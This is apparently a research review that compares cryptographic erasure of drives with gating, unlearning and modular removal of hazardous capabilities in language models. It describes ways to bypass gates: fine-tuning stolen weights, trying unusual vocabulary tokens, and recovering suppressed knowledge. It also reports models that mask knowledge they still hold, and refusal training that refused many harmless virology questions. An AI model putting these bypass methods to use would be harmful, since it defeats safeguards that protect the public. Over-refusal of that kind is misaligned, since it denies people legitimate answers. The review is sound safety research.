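Recovering encrypted data takes only as much effort as the easier of two attacks, breaking the cipher or guessing the key. If the drive destroys a wrapping key, which encrypts the data key, an attacker could also try to break that wrapping. If a copy of the key survives, recovery takes only the effort of finding it.

Under this rule, cryptographic erase is acceptable only if the drive encrypted the data from the start. If the owner turned encryption on later, unencrypted remnants may survive in the reserve, and destroying the key does not affect them. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against relying on the method when the owner does not know whether the drive ever stored data unencrypted.

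The key also has to be strong, which depends on both its length and the randomness of the generator that produced it. An attacker who knows that the generator could produce only a million different keys needs to try only those million, however long each key is. BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, reports that the final version calls for algorithms with at least 128 bits of security.

No usable copy of the key may survive. This is hardest to ensure when someone manages the keys outside the drive, such as in a backup or with an escrow agent who holds a copy for emergencies. The draft allows cryptographic erase in such cases only if the organisation is highly confident about where the keys went and who protected them. According to NIST's announcement of the final version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the revision clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable.

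Buyers still need to interpret a drive's report that an erase succeeded. The draft includes a sample statement for an imaginary manufacturer, "Acme", whose drive does not encrypt its device logs and keeps them after the erase. If the location that stores the key is defective, the drive tries to rewrite it, continues, and reports success if everything else went well. A buyer who reads this statement knows to ask whether part of the old key could still be on the disk.

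### Searching for a 128-bit key

A 128-bit key has

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possible values. On average an attacker has to try half of them, or 1.7 × 10³⁸. Suppose that the attacker owns a billion machines and each one tests a trillion keys per second. Together they test 10²¹ keys per second and need about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which is around 5.4 billion years.

A weak password can defeat this protection. Suppose the drive encrypts its 128-bit key with a key made from a password, and the attacker knows the password is one of 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possibilities. One of the machines above could try them all in about a second. Designers deliberately slow the conversion from password to key, but even at a million guesses per second the search would take less than 13 days.

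The search also takes that long only if the attacker has no shortcut. Nobody has proved this for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher most drives use. Engineers trust AES because its design is public and cryptographers have been trying to break it since the late 1990s without finding a practical attack on the full cipher. Cryptographic erase therefore relies on the exact number of possible keys and a well-tested belief that nobody can do much better than try them.

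That belief could turn out to be wrong, and a patient adversary may keep a stolen drive until it does. Connolly reports that the final version urges caution with data that will remain sensitive for a long time, partly because of quantum computers. An ideal quantum computer could find a 128-bit key in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps. The steps must run one after another, so the search would still take almost 600 years at a billion steps per second. A 256-bit key would raise the number of steps to about 2¹²⁸.

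### Drives that kept the key

Losing the password to an encrypted drive does not always amount to wiping it. Meijer and van Gastel showed this in 2018 and 2019 in *Self-encrypting deception*, where they reverse-engineered the internal software of several solid-state drives from three vendors. Those vendors together accounted for roughly 60% of such drives sold between 2014 and 2018. On many models, the researchers could recover all the data from a locked, switched-off drive without any password or key.

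Two of the drives, both from Crucial, had the simplest version of the flaw. Each drive compared the password with a stored value and unlocked if the two matched. But it did not use the password to produce the encryption key, so everything needed to read the data was already on the drive. Meijer and van Gastel changed the checking routine on one of them to accept any password, and the drive then unlocked and decrypted its contents as usual, so they did not have to break the cipher.

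A later Crucial drive did use the password to protect the key. However, the normal setup process also stored the same key in several other places, where anyone who could reach it could unlock it with an empty password.

A firm that forgot its password and sold such a drive would have lost its own access but left the data available to a skilled buyer. Telling the drive to destroy the encryption key should have been much safer, because making a drive accept every password does not restore a destroyed key. Even then, a copy of the key might have survived. Drives spread wear by writing new data to a fresh location, so when a drive replaces an unprotected key with a wrapped one, the unprotected copy may remain in the drive's reserve space for some time.

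Meijer and van Gastel trace some of these flaws to the standards the drives followed. An older standard for disk passwords was meant only to control access, so a manufacturer could comply without encrypting anything. Manufacturers later reused those passwords for encryption, with no guidance on how to connect the two. A newer standard does require encryption, but it has so many features, such as several passwords for separately locked regions, that it is difficult to implement safely. The compliance tests checked only whether a drive responded correctly to a sequence of commands, so a drive that rejected wrong passwords would pass even if its encryption key was stored unprotected.

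The flaws also affected people who had never chosen hardware encryption, because BitLocker, the encryption program in Microsoft Windows, by default relied on a drive's encryption instead of its own when the drive advertised that feature. The researchers told most of the manufacturers in early 2018 and the public that November, and the manufacturers began to prepare updates. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, lists Western Digital among the affected vendors, while Seagate replied that its drives had certified protections against these attacks.

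### Least privilege and complete mediation

The drives in this study used a form of access control. They stored data that was readable, or that they could make readable, and restricted access to it. Most of the theory of good access control dates from the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out design principles that security engineers still teach.

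Under the principle of least privilege, every user and program should have only the access needed for the job. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a company whose sales staff don't need its source code and whose engineers don't need customers' personal details, even though both kinds of data may be equally confidential. Applied to a hazardous capability, the principle would let an approved virologist use only the part her project requires and would give her colleagues no access.

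Another principle is complete mediation, which requires a system to check every attempt to reach every protected object, including attempts during maintenance, start-up and recovery. Some of the drives Meijer and van Gastel studied failed this test because they had diagnostic commands that let an engineer rewrite parts of the drive's memory and so interfere with the password check.

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson had already described the kind of mechanism that could provide complete mediation, which he called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to read or change data, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of who may do what. Anderson required that the system always invoke the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

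The Crucial drives failed Anderson's requirement on tampering, because the researchers could rewrite the check. The newer drive standard makes it hard to keep the mechanism small, since each added password and region gives the designer more to get right. Gates for language models also fall short of Anderson's requirements. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without invoking an outside classifier, and can tamper with a gate inside the weights. A classifier may also be a neural network with millions of weights, which nobody can analyse completely.

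### What access control adds and what it costs

Access control decisions can be changed later. An administrator can restore a user's rights after a mistake, close an account when a project ends, or open a record needed in court. Deletion cannot be undone, so Chandramouli and Hibbard advise owners to consult their records officers before they wipe anything. US law forbids federal agencies to destroy official records except through set procedures. A developer that erased knowledge of software vulnerabilities from its only model would likewise be unable to help a hospital respond to a cyberattack.

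A gate can also give different people different rights and log how they use them. An auditor can then find out who opened the gate, when and why. With deletion, an auditor can usually check only a certificate, although much less can go wrong afterwards.

Locked data can still be stolen or misused. NIST's key management guidance (2012) compares a key to the combination of a safe, since even the strongest safe gives no protection against someone who knows the combination. An insider may already know the combination, and an outsider may trick an employee into revealing it or steal an approved user's credentials, making the outsider's requests look legitimate.

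Misconfiguration may be just as damaging. Some drives have a factory-set master password in addition to the one the owner chooses. Anyone who knows the master password can open the drive unless the owner changes or disables it. On one drive that Meijer and van Gastel tested, the factory-set password was empty, and it could still give access to the key after the owner had officially disabled it.

These risks also accumulate. Suppose that there is a 1% chance each year that someone gets through the controls, and that each year is independent of the others. Over 20 years the chance of at least one breach is

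1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The 1% is only an illustration, and a good security team may do much better, but the total risk keeps growing for as long as the material exists and remains dangerous. After a sound deletion, the main remaining risks are an overlooked copy and a new recovery technique, and access control has both of these as well as its own.

### Where access control ends and deletion begins

Security practice suggests a fairly clear line between locked and deleted data. While a usable key exists, the data are under access control, however few people can reach the key. The data count as deleted once every copy of the key is gone and nobody knows a way around it. Any key that a skilled attacker could find or reconstruct has to count as usable, since otherwise data on the faulty Crucial drives would have counted as deleted whenever the owners forgot their passwords.

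| Situation | What remains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has forgotten the password, but the drive can still produce the key | A usable key | Access control |
| An escrow agent holds the only copy of the key | A usable key | Access control |
| Five directors each hold a share of the key, and any three can rebuild it | A usable key | Access control |
| The organisation keeps the key and promises never to use it, as with data put "beyond use" | A usable key | Access control |
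| The drive has overwritten every copy of a strong key | Ciphertext | Deletion |
| The keys are gone, but an unencrypted backup exists | A readable copy elsewhere | Purged drive, surviving data |
| The keys are gone, but researchers later break the cipher | Ciphertext that they can read | Deletion that has failed |

The five directors can still recover the data whenever three of them agree, or when a court or a criminal compels them to, so someone who was told that the data had been deleted would be right to feel misled. Requiring three people to cooperate is nonetheless a real improvement on trusting one, because it makes misuse by a single insider much harder. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this kind of arrangement under the name separation of privilege.

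The last row is a problem for any definition based on effort, because the effort needed to recover data can fall over time. A claim of deletion therefore needs a date and a statement of what attackers could do at the time. If the cipher is later broken, an owner who still has the drive can melt it, but an owner whose drive was stolen years ago can do nothing.

Locked data does not count as deleted while a company keeps the key, even if the company has excellent reasons for keeping the key and guards it so well that nobody ever misuses it. Such a company has good access control and can describe it as that.

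### Does a neural network have a key?

Destroying every copy of a long secret token would not make a gated model count as erased, even though nobody could guess a token of 128 random bits by typing. A token gate does not encrypt the weights, so it has the same weakness as the early Crucial drives. The token controls whether the model uses its knowledge, but isn't needed to read that knowledge.

An attacker who holds the weights can therefore get past the lost token by fine-tuning, because neural networks don't behave like ciphers. Cryptographers design a cipher so that a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does. If the attacker could tell whether each bit was right, he could settle the bits one at a time, with at most two tries for each, and open the drive within 256 tries.

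Neural networks are trained by calculating which small changes to the weights would improve the predictions, a kind of feedback that ciphers are designed not to give an attacker. Someone who fine-tunes a locked model can use this feedback too, and any hazardous knowledge still in the weights makes the training faster.

There is also a ceiling on how hard a capability can be to restore. The attacker can always throw the locked model away and train a new one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. For the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which had 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion training tokens, this gives

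6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² ≈ 2⁷⁴ operations.

That is a great deal of computing for an individual, but 2¹²⁸ is about 18 quadrillion times larger, and testing a single key takes many operations. A customer's file can be gone for good if the only copy was on the drive, but somebody can teach a model a removed capability again from books, papers and experiments. It would be unreasonable to require a developer to make relearning as hard as finding a 128-bit key, since even a model that never had the capability would fail that test.

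Cryptography suggests a reasonable relative standard. Cryptographers consider a cipher sound when nobody knows a way to break it that is much faster than trying every key. The condition C(M)/C(F) ≈ 1, which defines erasure by cost, applies the same kind of standard to a model. It requires that what remains in the model give an attacker no useful shortcut compared with the filtered control.

The evidence for that claim is much weaker for neural networks. A successful attack shows that relearning takes no more effort than the attacker used, but a failed attack does not show that it takes more, because someone else may try a better method. Ciphers have this problem too, but thousands of people have studied the same few ciphers for decades, whereas an unlearning method may be a few months old and its effect can vary from one model to another. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised a similar difficulty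 in 1975. They wanted designers to compare the effort needed to defeat a protection with the attacker's resources, but noted that this effort is often impossible to calculate, because attackers look for a mistake in the system and nobody can reliably predict how long finding one will take.

A company that wants to retire a model can encrypt the whole model file, destroy the key and delete the unencrypted copies. If it does this properly, the model is gone in the same sense as the contents of a purged drive. This doesn't work for a model the company wants to keep running, because ordinary hardware needs the decrypted weights to compute an answer.

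A more promising design would put the hazardous capability in a separate module, which the developer could encrypt while running the rest of the model without it. If the developer kept the key for approved users, the module would be under access control. Destroying the key would delete the module, but it would remove the capability from the model only if the hazardous knowledge had never entered the other weights. NIST places the same condition on drives, where the owner must have encrypted the data from the start. The condition is harder to meet in a neural network because ordinary training does not confine knowledge of a subject to one set of weights.

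## How do gates inside and around a language model work?

AI companies mostly gate their models with external classifiers, which leave the weights unchanged. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, point out that a company can give each customer a different filter policy, but the underlying model keeps the capability under every policy. To give a customer a model without the capability, the company has to train, test and maintain a separate one. Researchers have therefore tried to build gates into the weights, so that one model can serve a virologist and an anonymous member of the public differently.

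What such a gate can achieve depends on how far the hazardous knowledge can be separated from the rest of the model. A secret token controls when the model uses the knowledge but leaves it mixed through the weights. Adjustable ranks switch off some of the computation behind the knowledge. Gradient routing trains the knowledge into a part of the model that the developer can delete.

### Token Inoculation

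Lee and colleagues call their token gate Token Inoculation. They give a finished chat model two more rounds of training. The first round uses 5,000 biology documents and 10,000 general ones, with a special token before each hazardous sentence.

They choose these sentences with a rough scale of hazard. They first use keywords to collect two sets of sentences, one about laboratory manipulation (with keywords such as "plasmid") and one about clinical medicine (with keywords such as "patient"). A separate program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The scale is the direction from the average clinical sentence to the average laboratory sentence, and any sentence that scores above 0.15 gets the token. This marks 40.5% of the sentences in the biology documents, including many that are not very dangerous. For example, in a paper on Epstein-Barr virus, which causes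 glandular fever, the token went in front of a sentence about which immune cells keep the infection under control.

The second round uses 2,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The model learns to give the correct answer when the token comes directly before it, and on 500 of them it also learns to refuse when there is no token. Another 7,089 ordinary examples preserve its general skills. The training never rewards the model for writing the token. Afterwards, the provider's software leaves the token out for the public and could insert it for an approved user.

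Lee and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba. They compared their method with RMU and with refusal training that used the same refusals but left out the hazardous answers. They measured general knowledge as the average score on three parts of MMLU: biology, virology and the non-science subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|
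| Untreated | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |

Refusal training alone blocked the most hazardous answers, but it also made the model refuse a lot of harmless biology. The token gate kept much more of the model's usefulness. The gate worked less well on Llama 3.1-8B, a smaller model from Meta, where the hazardous score fell only to 30.2% and the MMLU average dropped from 71.9% to 56.2%.

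When the provider's software inserted the token at the start of the reply, the Qwen model scored 80.4% on hazardous biology and refused no questions. The gate had therefore erased none of the knowledge that WMDP measures. Without the token, the model also refused about a quarter of the ordinary virology questions, so the public loses answers that approved users still get.

Lee and colleagues found that, at a late layer, adding the token lowered the scores of words such as "Sorry" and "Cannot" and raised the score of "virus". They then trained a version without marking any sentences in the first round. In that version, the token still made refusal words less likely but no longer made "virus" more likely, and the hazardous score without the token fell only to 36.9%. The second round seems to make the token control refusal, while the marked documents link that control to a subject.

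### Does a model refuse better when it knows more?

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned more of the hazardous material. Dangerous and harmless biology share most of their vocabulary, so a model that has only learned to refuse tends to base its refusals on the subject. A model that has also learned the answers can base them on what a particular answer would reveal. Of 166 ordinary virology questions, the model with only refusal training refused 97, and the token-gated model refused 33.

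To test the idea, they trained 25 versions of the model and varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training questions from 30% to 100%. They measured how selective each version was:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions).

A model scores 0.8 for selectivity if it refuses 90% of hazardous questions and 18% of harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both at the same rate. Lee and colleagues excluded one run because its refusal rates fell outside their limits. Across the other 24 runs, models that showed more hazardous knowledge when given the token tended to be more selective (rank correlation 0.54).

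If this holds generally, gating and erasure conflict, because a developer who wants a precise gate has a reason to keep the hazardous knowledge and even strengthen it. That makes the model more dangerous if the gate fails. But the evidence is only moderate. It comes from one model and one subject, and the experiment compared models that had learned more or fewer wrong answers, which is not quite the same as comparing a model that has learned the material with one that was never exposed to it.

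The design does not defend against anyone who holds the weights, so Lee and colleagues accept that an open-weight release would need further defences that act on the weights. Someone who stole the weights might not need to fine-tune the model, because the token has its own entry in the vocabulary and they could try the unusual entries one by one.

### Turning down a model's rank

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle of least privilege to the computation inside a model. It defines a user's privilege as the set of computations the model can reach while answering that user. An output filter leaves all of these computations reachable, whereas lowering the privilege makes some of them unreachable until someone raises it again.

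Their method relies on the fact that a language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices. They replace a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A. Matrix A turns the input into a list of intermediate numbers, and B combines these into the output. At privilege level g, the model uses only the first g intermediate numbers, so the matrix becomes

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g,

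where Bᵢ is the i-th column of B and Aᵢ is the i-th row of A. The number of terms limits the rank of the matrix, roughly the number of independent patterns it can pass on. Level 3 uses everything that level 2 uses and adds one more term, so raising the level can only add to what the model can compute.

Cutting off the later terms badly degrades an ordinary model's performance, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tune the model first. At each step, they train it at both the full level and one lower level chosen at random. In their complete design, a monitor gathers signals about a request, such as its apparent risk. An allocator turns those signals into a privilege level, and an enforcer applies that level during the computation.

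Vanagas and colleagues give every user a personal profile. In Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller Alibaba model, they give each of 84 matrices its own dial with ten levels, which allows 10⁸⁴ combinations. That is too many to test, so they estimate how much each dial affects hazardous answers compared with useful ones, measure a shortlist, and search for good combinations. The initial fine-tuning took 23 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Adding another user requires a new search but no more training.

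### A lattice of permissions

The possible settings form a mathematical lattice, which gives exact rules for combining restrictions. Suppose a model has three dials, each running from 1 to 10. A profile that restricts biology might set them to (4, 10, 10), and one that restricts chemistry might set them to (10, 6, 10).

A user who must not have access to either subject gets the lower of the two profiles' levels on each dial, (4, 6, 10). This is called the meet of the profiles. Taking the higher level on each dial gives their join, (10, 10, 10), which is the unrestricted model.

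The join matters when users share their answers. Two users might both be barred from biology, one through the first dial and the other through the second. Each profile may work well alone, but the users can put every question to both versions of the model and keep the better reply. Vanagas and colleagues show that the join is the smallest setting that covers everything either user can reach. A developer that wants a guarantee against such pooling therefore has to test the join as well as the separate profiles. In their experiments, the joins were barely weaker than the unrestricted model because the profiles mostly used different dials.

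### Separation and the masking gap

Vanagas and colleagues distinguish between a model that cannot work out an answer and one that works it out but does not give it. A setting achieves behavioural separation on a hazardous subject if

accuracy of the model's answers ≤ chance + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Representational separation applies the same kind of limit to what someone can read from inside the model:

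accuracy of the best probe ≤ chance + δ.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to pick out the right answer from the model's internal activity. Let ε\* and δ\* be the smallest tolerances at which the two conditions hold. The masking gap is then

μ = δ\* − ε\*.

On a four-option test, guessing scores 25%. If the model's accuracy falls to 27% but a probe still finds the right answer 60% of the time, ε\* is 2 points, δ\* is 35 and the masking gap is 33. The model still has most of the knowledge but suppresses it in its answers. If the probe's accuracy falls to 29%, the gap is only 2 points.

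Vanagas and colleagues call a setting a "gate" only if it takes the capability away, and a "filter" if it withholds the capability's output. By these definitions, Token Inoculation is probably a filter, since Lee and colleagues think their model decides whether to refuse partly based on the answer it would otherwise give.

To measure the rank gates fairly, Vanagas and colleagues split each test in half. They used one half to search for profiles and looked at the other only once, at the end. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, and how far the unrestricted model scored above chance on the held-out half.

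| Profile | Fall on the search half | Fall on the held-out half | Unrestricted score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 40.1 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 22.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 16.6 |

On the held-out questions, the biology profile lowered the model's score only from about 65% to 61%, and the cybersecurity profile raised the score by a point. None of these profiles comes close to blocking the model's access to a hazardous subject. Rank gating has some promising mathematics, but so far it has produced only a weak gate.

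The masking gaps were small. For comparison, Vanagas and colleagues built a pure filter that shuffled the scores of the four answer letters after the model had finished computing. The biology profile had 13% of that filter's masking gap, the chemistry profile 7% and the cybersecurity profile −5%. They conclude that their gates remove what they suppress instead of hiding it. This may be right, but the gates suppressed so little that there was not much to classify as removed or hidden. The probes were also linear, the simplest kind, and when the researchers probed each layer, they could still read hazardous knowledge at the final one.

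Vanagas and colleagues also tested a prediction that profiles which only masked a capability would lose some of their effect when combined with other profiles, which would let an inspector detect masking just by asking questions. The correlation was 0.88 on the search half but −0.39 on the held-out half, and they reported the detector as a failure. Anyone who evaluates a gate on the questions the developer used to tune it could be misled in the same way.

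### Why restrictions combine better than usefulness

Turning down a dial sometimes helps the model with hazardous questions. When Vanagas and colleagues turned down dials one at a time, 383 of their 2,016 measurements showed higher accuracy, by up to 4.3 points. A meet could therefore score higher on hazardous questions than one of its two profiles, so combining restrictions is not guaranteed to be safe. But the combinations mostly worked as hoped. The meet of the biology and chemistry profiles cut held-out accuracy by 6.8 points in biology and 6.9 in chemistry, more than either profile did alone.

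Usefulness has no such protection, because an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose that the model prefers the right answer to a history question by a margin of 10, and that each of two profiles reduces the margin by 6. With either profile alone the margin is 4, and the model still answers correctly. With both, the margin is

10 − 6 − 6 = −2,

and the answer is wrong. If every question had this margin, two profiles that each cost nothing would together cost the model every correct answer. There is therefore no way to calculate a limit on the damage from the damage that each profile does separately.

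Vanagas and colleagues found a case of this in SmolLM2-1.7B, a second small model. No single profile changed its score on subjects such as history and law by more than 1.6 points, but applying all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. A developer with ten possible restrictions might have to test many combinations to learn which ones leave a usable product.

Rank gating also relies on users only sending questions and seeing answers. Vanagas and colleagues say it does not withstand changes to the weights, so it protects no better than a token against a thief who can fine-tune the model.

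### Training knowledge into its own weights

Gradient routing is meant to separate the hazardous knowledge while the model is learning it. For each piece of text, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight changes that would improve the prediction. Gradient routing lets only some weights change, depending on the subject of the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed the general method in 2024. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

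In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and set out to isolate biology. They reserved between 1.5% and just over 3% of the units in each layer for that subject and applied these rules:

- Text labelled as biology runs through the whole model but changes only the reserved weights.
- A random tenth of the other text runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
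- The remaining text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, Shilov and colleagues permanently set the reserved weights to zero, which is called ablation. To see how much biology was left, they fine-tuned the ablated model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. They did the same with models trained on filtered data and with a model that had undergone RMU unlearning. The last column shows each result divided by that of the model trained with the strictest filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. This estimates C(M)/C(F), with the strictly filtered model as the control.

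| Treatment | Biology text needed to recover | Ratio to strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | 0.14 |
| Filtering out biology only | 85 million tokens | 0.92 |
| Strict filtering | 92 million tokens | 1.00 |
| SGTM with ablation | 92 million tokens | 1.00 |

SGTM came about as close to erasure, by the cost definition, as a method can, even though the model was trained on every biology article in the training set. Ordinary training would have reached the same general knowledge with only about 5% less computing.

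These results call for some caution because the models are tiny by current standards and general biology is only a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also measured how well the models predict text, because models this small are too weak for a test such as WMDP. In their comparison with a filtered model of equal general ability, SGTM recovered faster in the early steps before the two curves met. They suspect that SGTM had erased some of its biology only superficially.

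### What happens to text without a label

Developers who label billions of pages will miss some hazardous documents. With data filtering, the model learns from every document they miss. Gradient routing partly remedies this through an effect researchers call absorption. Once training on labelled biology documents has made the reserved weights good at biology, the model also relies mostly on those weights when it processes an unlabelled biology article, so training on that article mostly changes those weights.

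Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, so in effect less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest was far smaller than a commercial system.

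### GRAM and the compute ratio

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several capabilities at once. Their design, called GRAM for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, adds a few small networks beside the main one in each layer. In their main experiment there was one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The output of a layer is

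h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m₅E₅(h_in).

Here h_in is the input, E₁ is the core network and E₂ to E₅ are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always 1. Turning off the virology module means setting its switch to 0.

During training, a batch of virology text runs through the core and the virology module. The module always learns from it, but the core does only some of the time. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module sometimes runs too, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

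The developer chooses what share of hazardous batches also change the core. In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues let half of the virology batches change the core. In smaller tests on children's stories, raising the share from 0 to 100% made the "removed" subjects almost as easy to recover as if nobody had isolated them. Having a separate module therefore does not guarantee that the knowledge is confined to it.

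To compare models, Roland and colleagues use a measure called the compute ratio. They first train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record its loss, the average error in its predictions, as training goes on. For another model M and a set of text D,

CR(M, D) = (baseline steps needed to match M's loss on D) / (baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss on D).

If M predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000 of its 10,000 steps, M has a compute ratio of 0.6 on virology. The ratio should be about 1 for a retained subject and as low as possible for a removed one. It differs from C(M)/C(F), which compares the effort of relearning and so should be close to 1 after erasure.

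Even a perfectly filtered model does not score 0, because virology papers are written in ordinary English and general training helps to predict them. The filtered model is therefore the sensible benchmark here too. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted text. The figures below are compute ratios on removed story topics for a 26-million-weight model, before and after 75 steps of fine-tuning on those topics.

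| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM behaved almost exactly like filtering, while the model treated with MaxEnt recovered nearly everything. An 800-million-weight model trained on the four realistic subjects showed the same pattern. GRAM needed one training run where filtering needed five, and its four modules allow 16 combinations of permissions. Virology performance stayed the same when Roland and colleagues switched on the other three modules, so granting extra permissions seems to work more smoothly in GRAM than adding restrictions does in a rank-gated model.

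### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The larger the model, the lower its compute ratio on removed subjects, both before and after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a large one also learns specialised facts that it can get only from the removed documents.

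Part of the growing resistance to fine-tuning comes from the design of the test. The simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens on each subject, whatever the size of the model. That was about 22% of the amount of text on the subject in the original training data for the model with 50 million weights, but only about 0.2% for the model with 5 billion. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect that someone with much more data could partly recover the capability even from a filtered model. A serious attacker could easily collect more than half a million tokens of virology, which is only a few books' worth.

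The two largest sizes also had only one training run each, and GRAM's virology result at 5 billion weights was above the trend because of a change in the training procedure. Nobody has shown that the modules stay separate through the later training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question, along with subjects that overlap too much for any method to divide.

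GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels in a test with a 400-million-weight model. Filtering treated every unlabelled document as ordinary text, so the model learned from it, and the filtered model's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM trained the core and all the modules on unlabelled text, and after ablation its ratio was 0.60. Absorption is the likely explanation, though Roland and colleagues have not confirmed it directly. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, with a compute ratio of 0.96 on core text compared with 0.99 for filtering.

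This result complicates measuring erasure against filtered models. Filtering misses hazardous data that is mislabeled, so a developer who compares a gated model with a badly filtered one could get a ratio near 1 even though both retain a good deal of hazardous knowledge.

### Deleting the module from one copy and keeping another

A switch set to 0 on the developer's servers is still a gate, because the module stays in memory and the software turns it on or off for each request. For open-weight releases, Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules from the file before publishing it. The developer could then keep the complete model for vetted users such as vaccine researchers.

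If the isolation worked, the capability can reasonably be called erased from the public copy. No token or switch will turn it back on, and restoring it by fine-tuning takes about as much work as it would in a filtered model. The developer, however, can still provide the capability whenever it likes. The capability is gone from the copy but is under access control in the organisation, much like data that has been purged from a drive when the company keeps a readable backup in a safe.

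The legal and engineering standards would treat this case differently. NIST's guidelines apply to a particular device, so the purged drive would meet them and the backup would be a separate matter. The Austrian data-protection authority's test counts the organisation's own effort, so a developer that kept the module would fail it. Both answers are reasonable, so a claim of removal has to name what the capability has been removed from. A developer that kept the module could truthfully say that the released model lacks the capability, but not that the developer has removed it altogether.

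The public and private copies are also less independent than they look. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module's contribution up from zero to full strength restored its capability to the baseline level. If the two copies share the same core, anyone who obtains the missing module can add it to a downloaded public copy. In the 5-billion-weight model, each module has about 351 million weights, which would fit in a file of roughly 700 megabytes. Because that file would work on every copy in circulation, a leak would let people undo an erasure that had passed every test on the day of release. The developer would therefore have to guard the file for as long as people kept those copies.

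A developer who wants to serve vetted users well may also have to accept weaker erasure in the public copy. Shilov and colleagues examined this trade-off in their Wikipedia models. With strict settings, the ablated copy's biology knowledge was equivalent to what ordinary training would produce with 1% of the computing. But the complete version reached only 15%, and would have been little use to a biologist. More relaxed settings raised the complete version to 70% but left 12% in the ablated copy, compared with 5% for a model trained without the biology articles. Shilov and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning only with the strict settings, so it is unclear whether the relaxed settings would still erase the knowledge from the ablated copy.

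A developer can get the same arrangement more simply by training the core on filtered data, freezing it, and then training a small add-on for each restricted subject. Roland and colleagues tested this with LoRA adapters, compact sets of extra weights, and found that it matched GRAM when all the labels were correct. The public copy is just a filtered model, so the developer does not have to argue that routing kept the hazardous knowledge out of the core. However, the adapters interfered with one another when several were active, and missing labels hurt this method as much as they hurt filtering.

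With either method, the developer could later give up the capability by destroying the module, its backups and every saved version of the complete model. The developer would then be in nearly the same position as someone who had downloaded the public copy, but might still have the labelled hazardous documents and could use them to train the module again.

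## Can suppressed knowledge be recovered?

Developers have to set up routing or modules before pretraining, so a developer that discovers hazardous knowledge in a finished model can only train a new one or apply unlearning. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly restored knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed, often with little effort. Newer methods resist recovery better, but most of the evidence for them comes from small models and brief attacks.

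### Retraining on some facts brings back others

Researchers can test unlearning by retraining the model on the forgotten material and seeing how quickly it improves, but the result is hard to interpret because the model may be learning the facts afresh. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divided the unwanted facts into two groups, T and V, and applied unlearning to both. They then retrained the model on T and tested it only on V.

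They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, learning the year of one historical event does not reveal the year of another. If the model gets better at V after training on T, its weights must still have contained the knowledge of V.

Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with invented people and random birth years. They took a model that had never seen these people, trained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. It scored at most 31.2%, against 25% for guessing, so the training taught it almost nothing about the people it was tested on.

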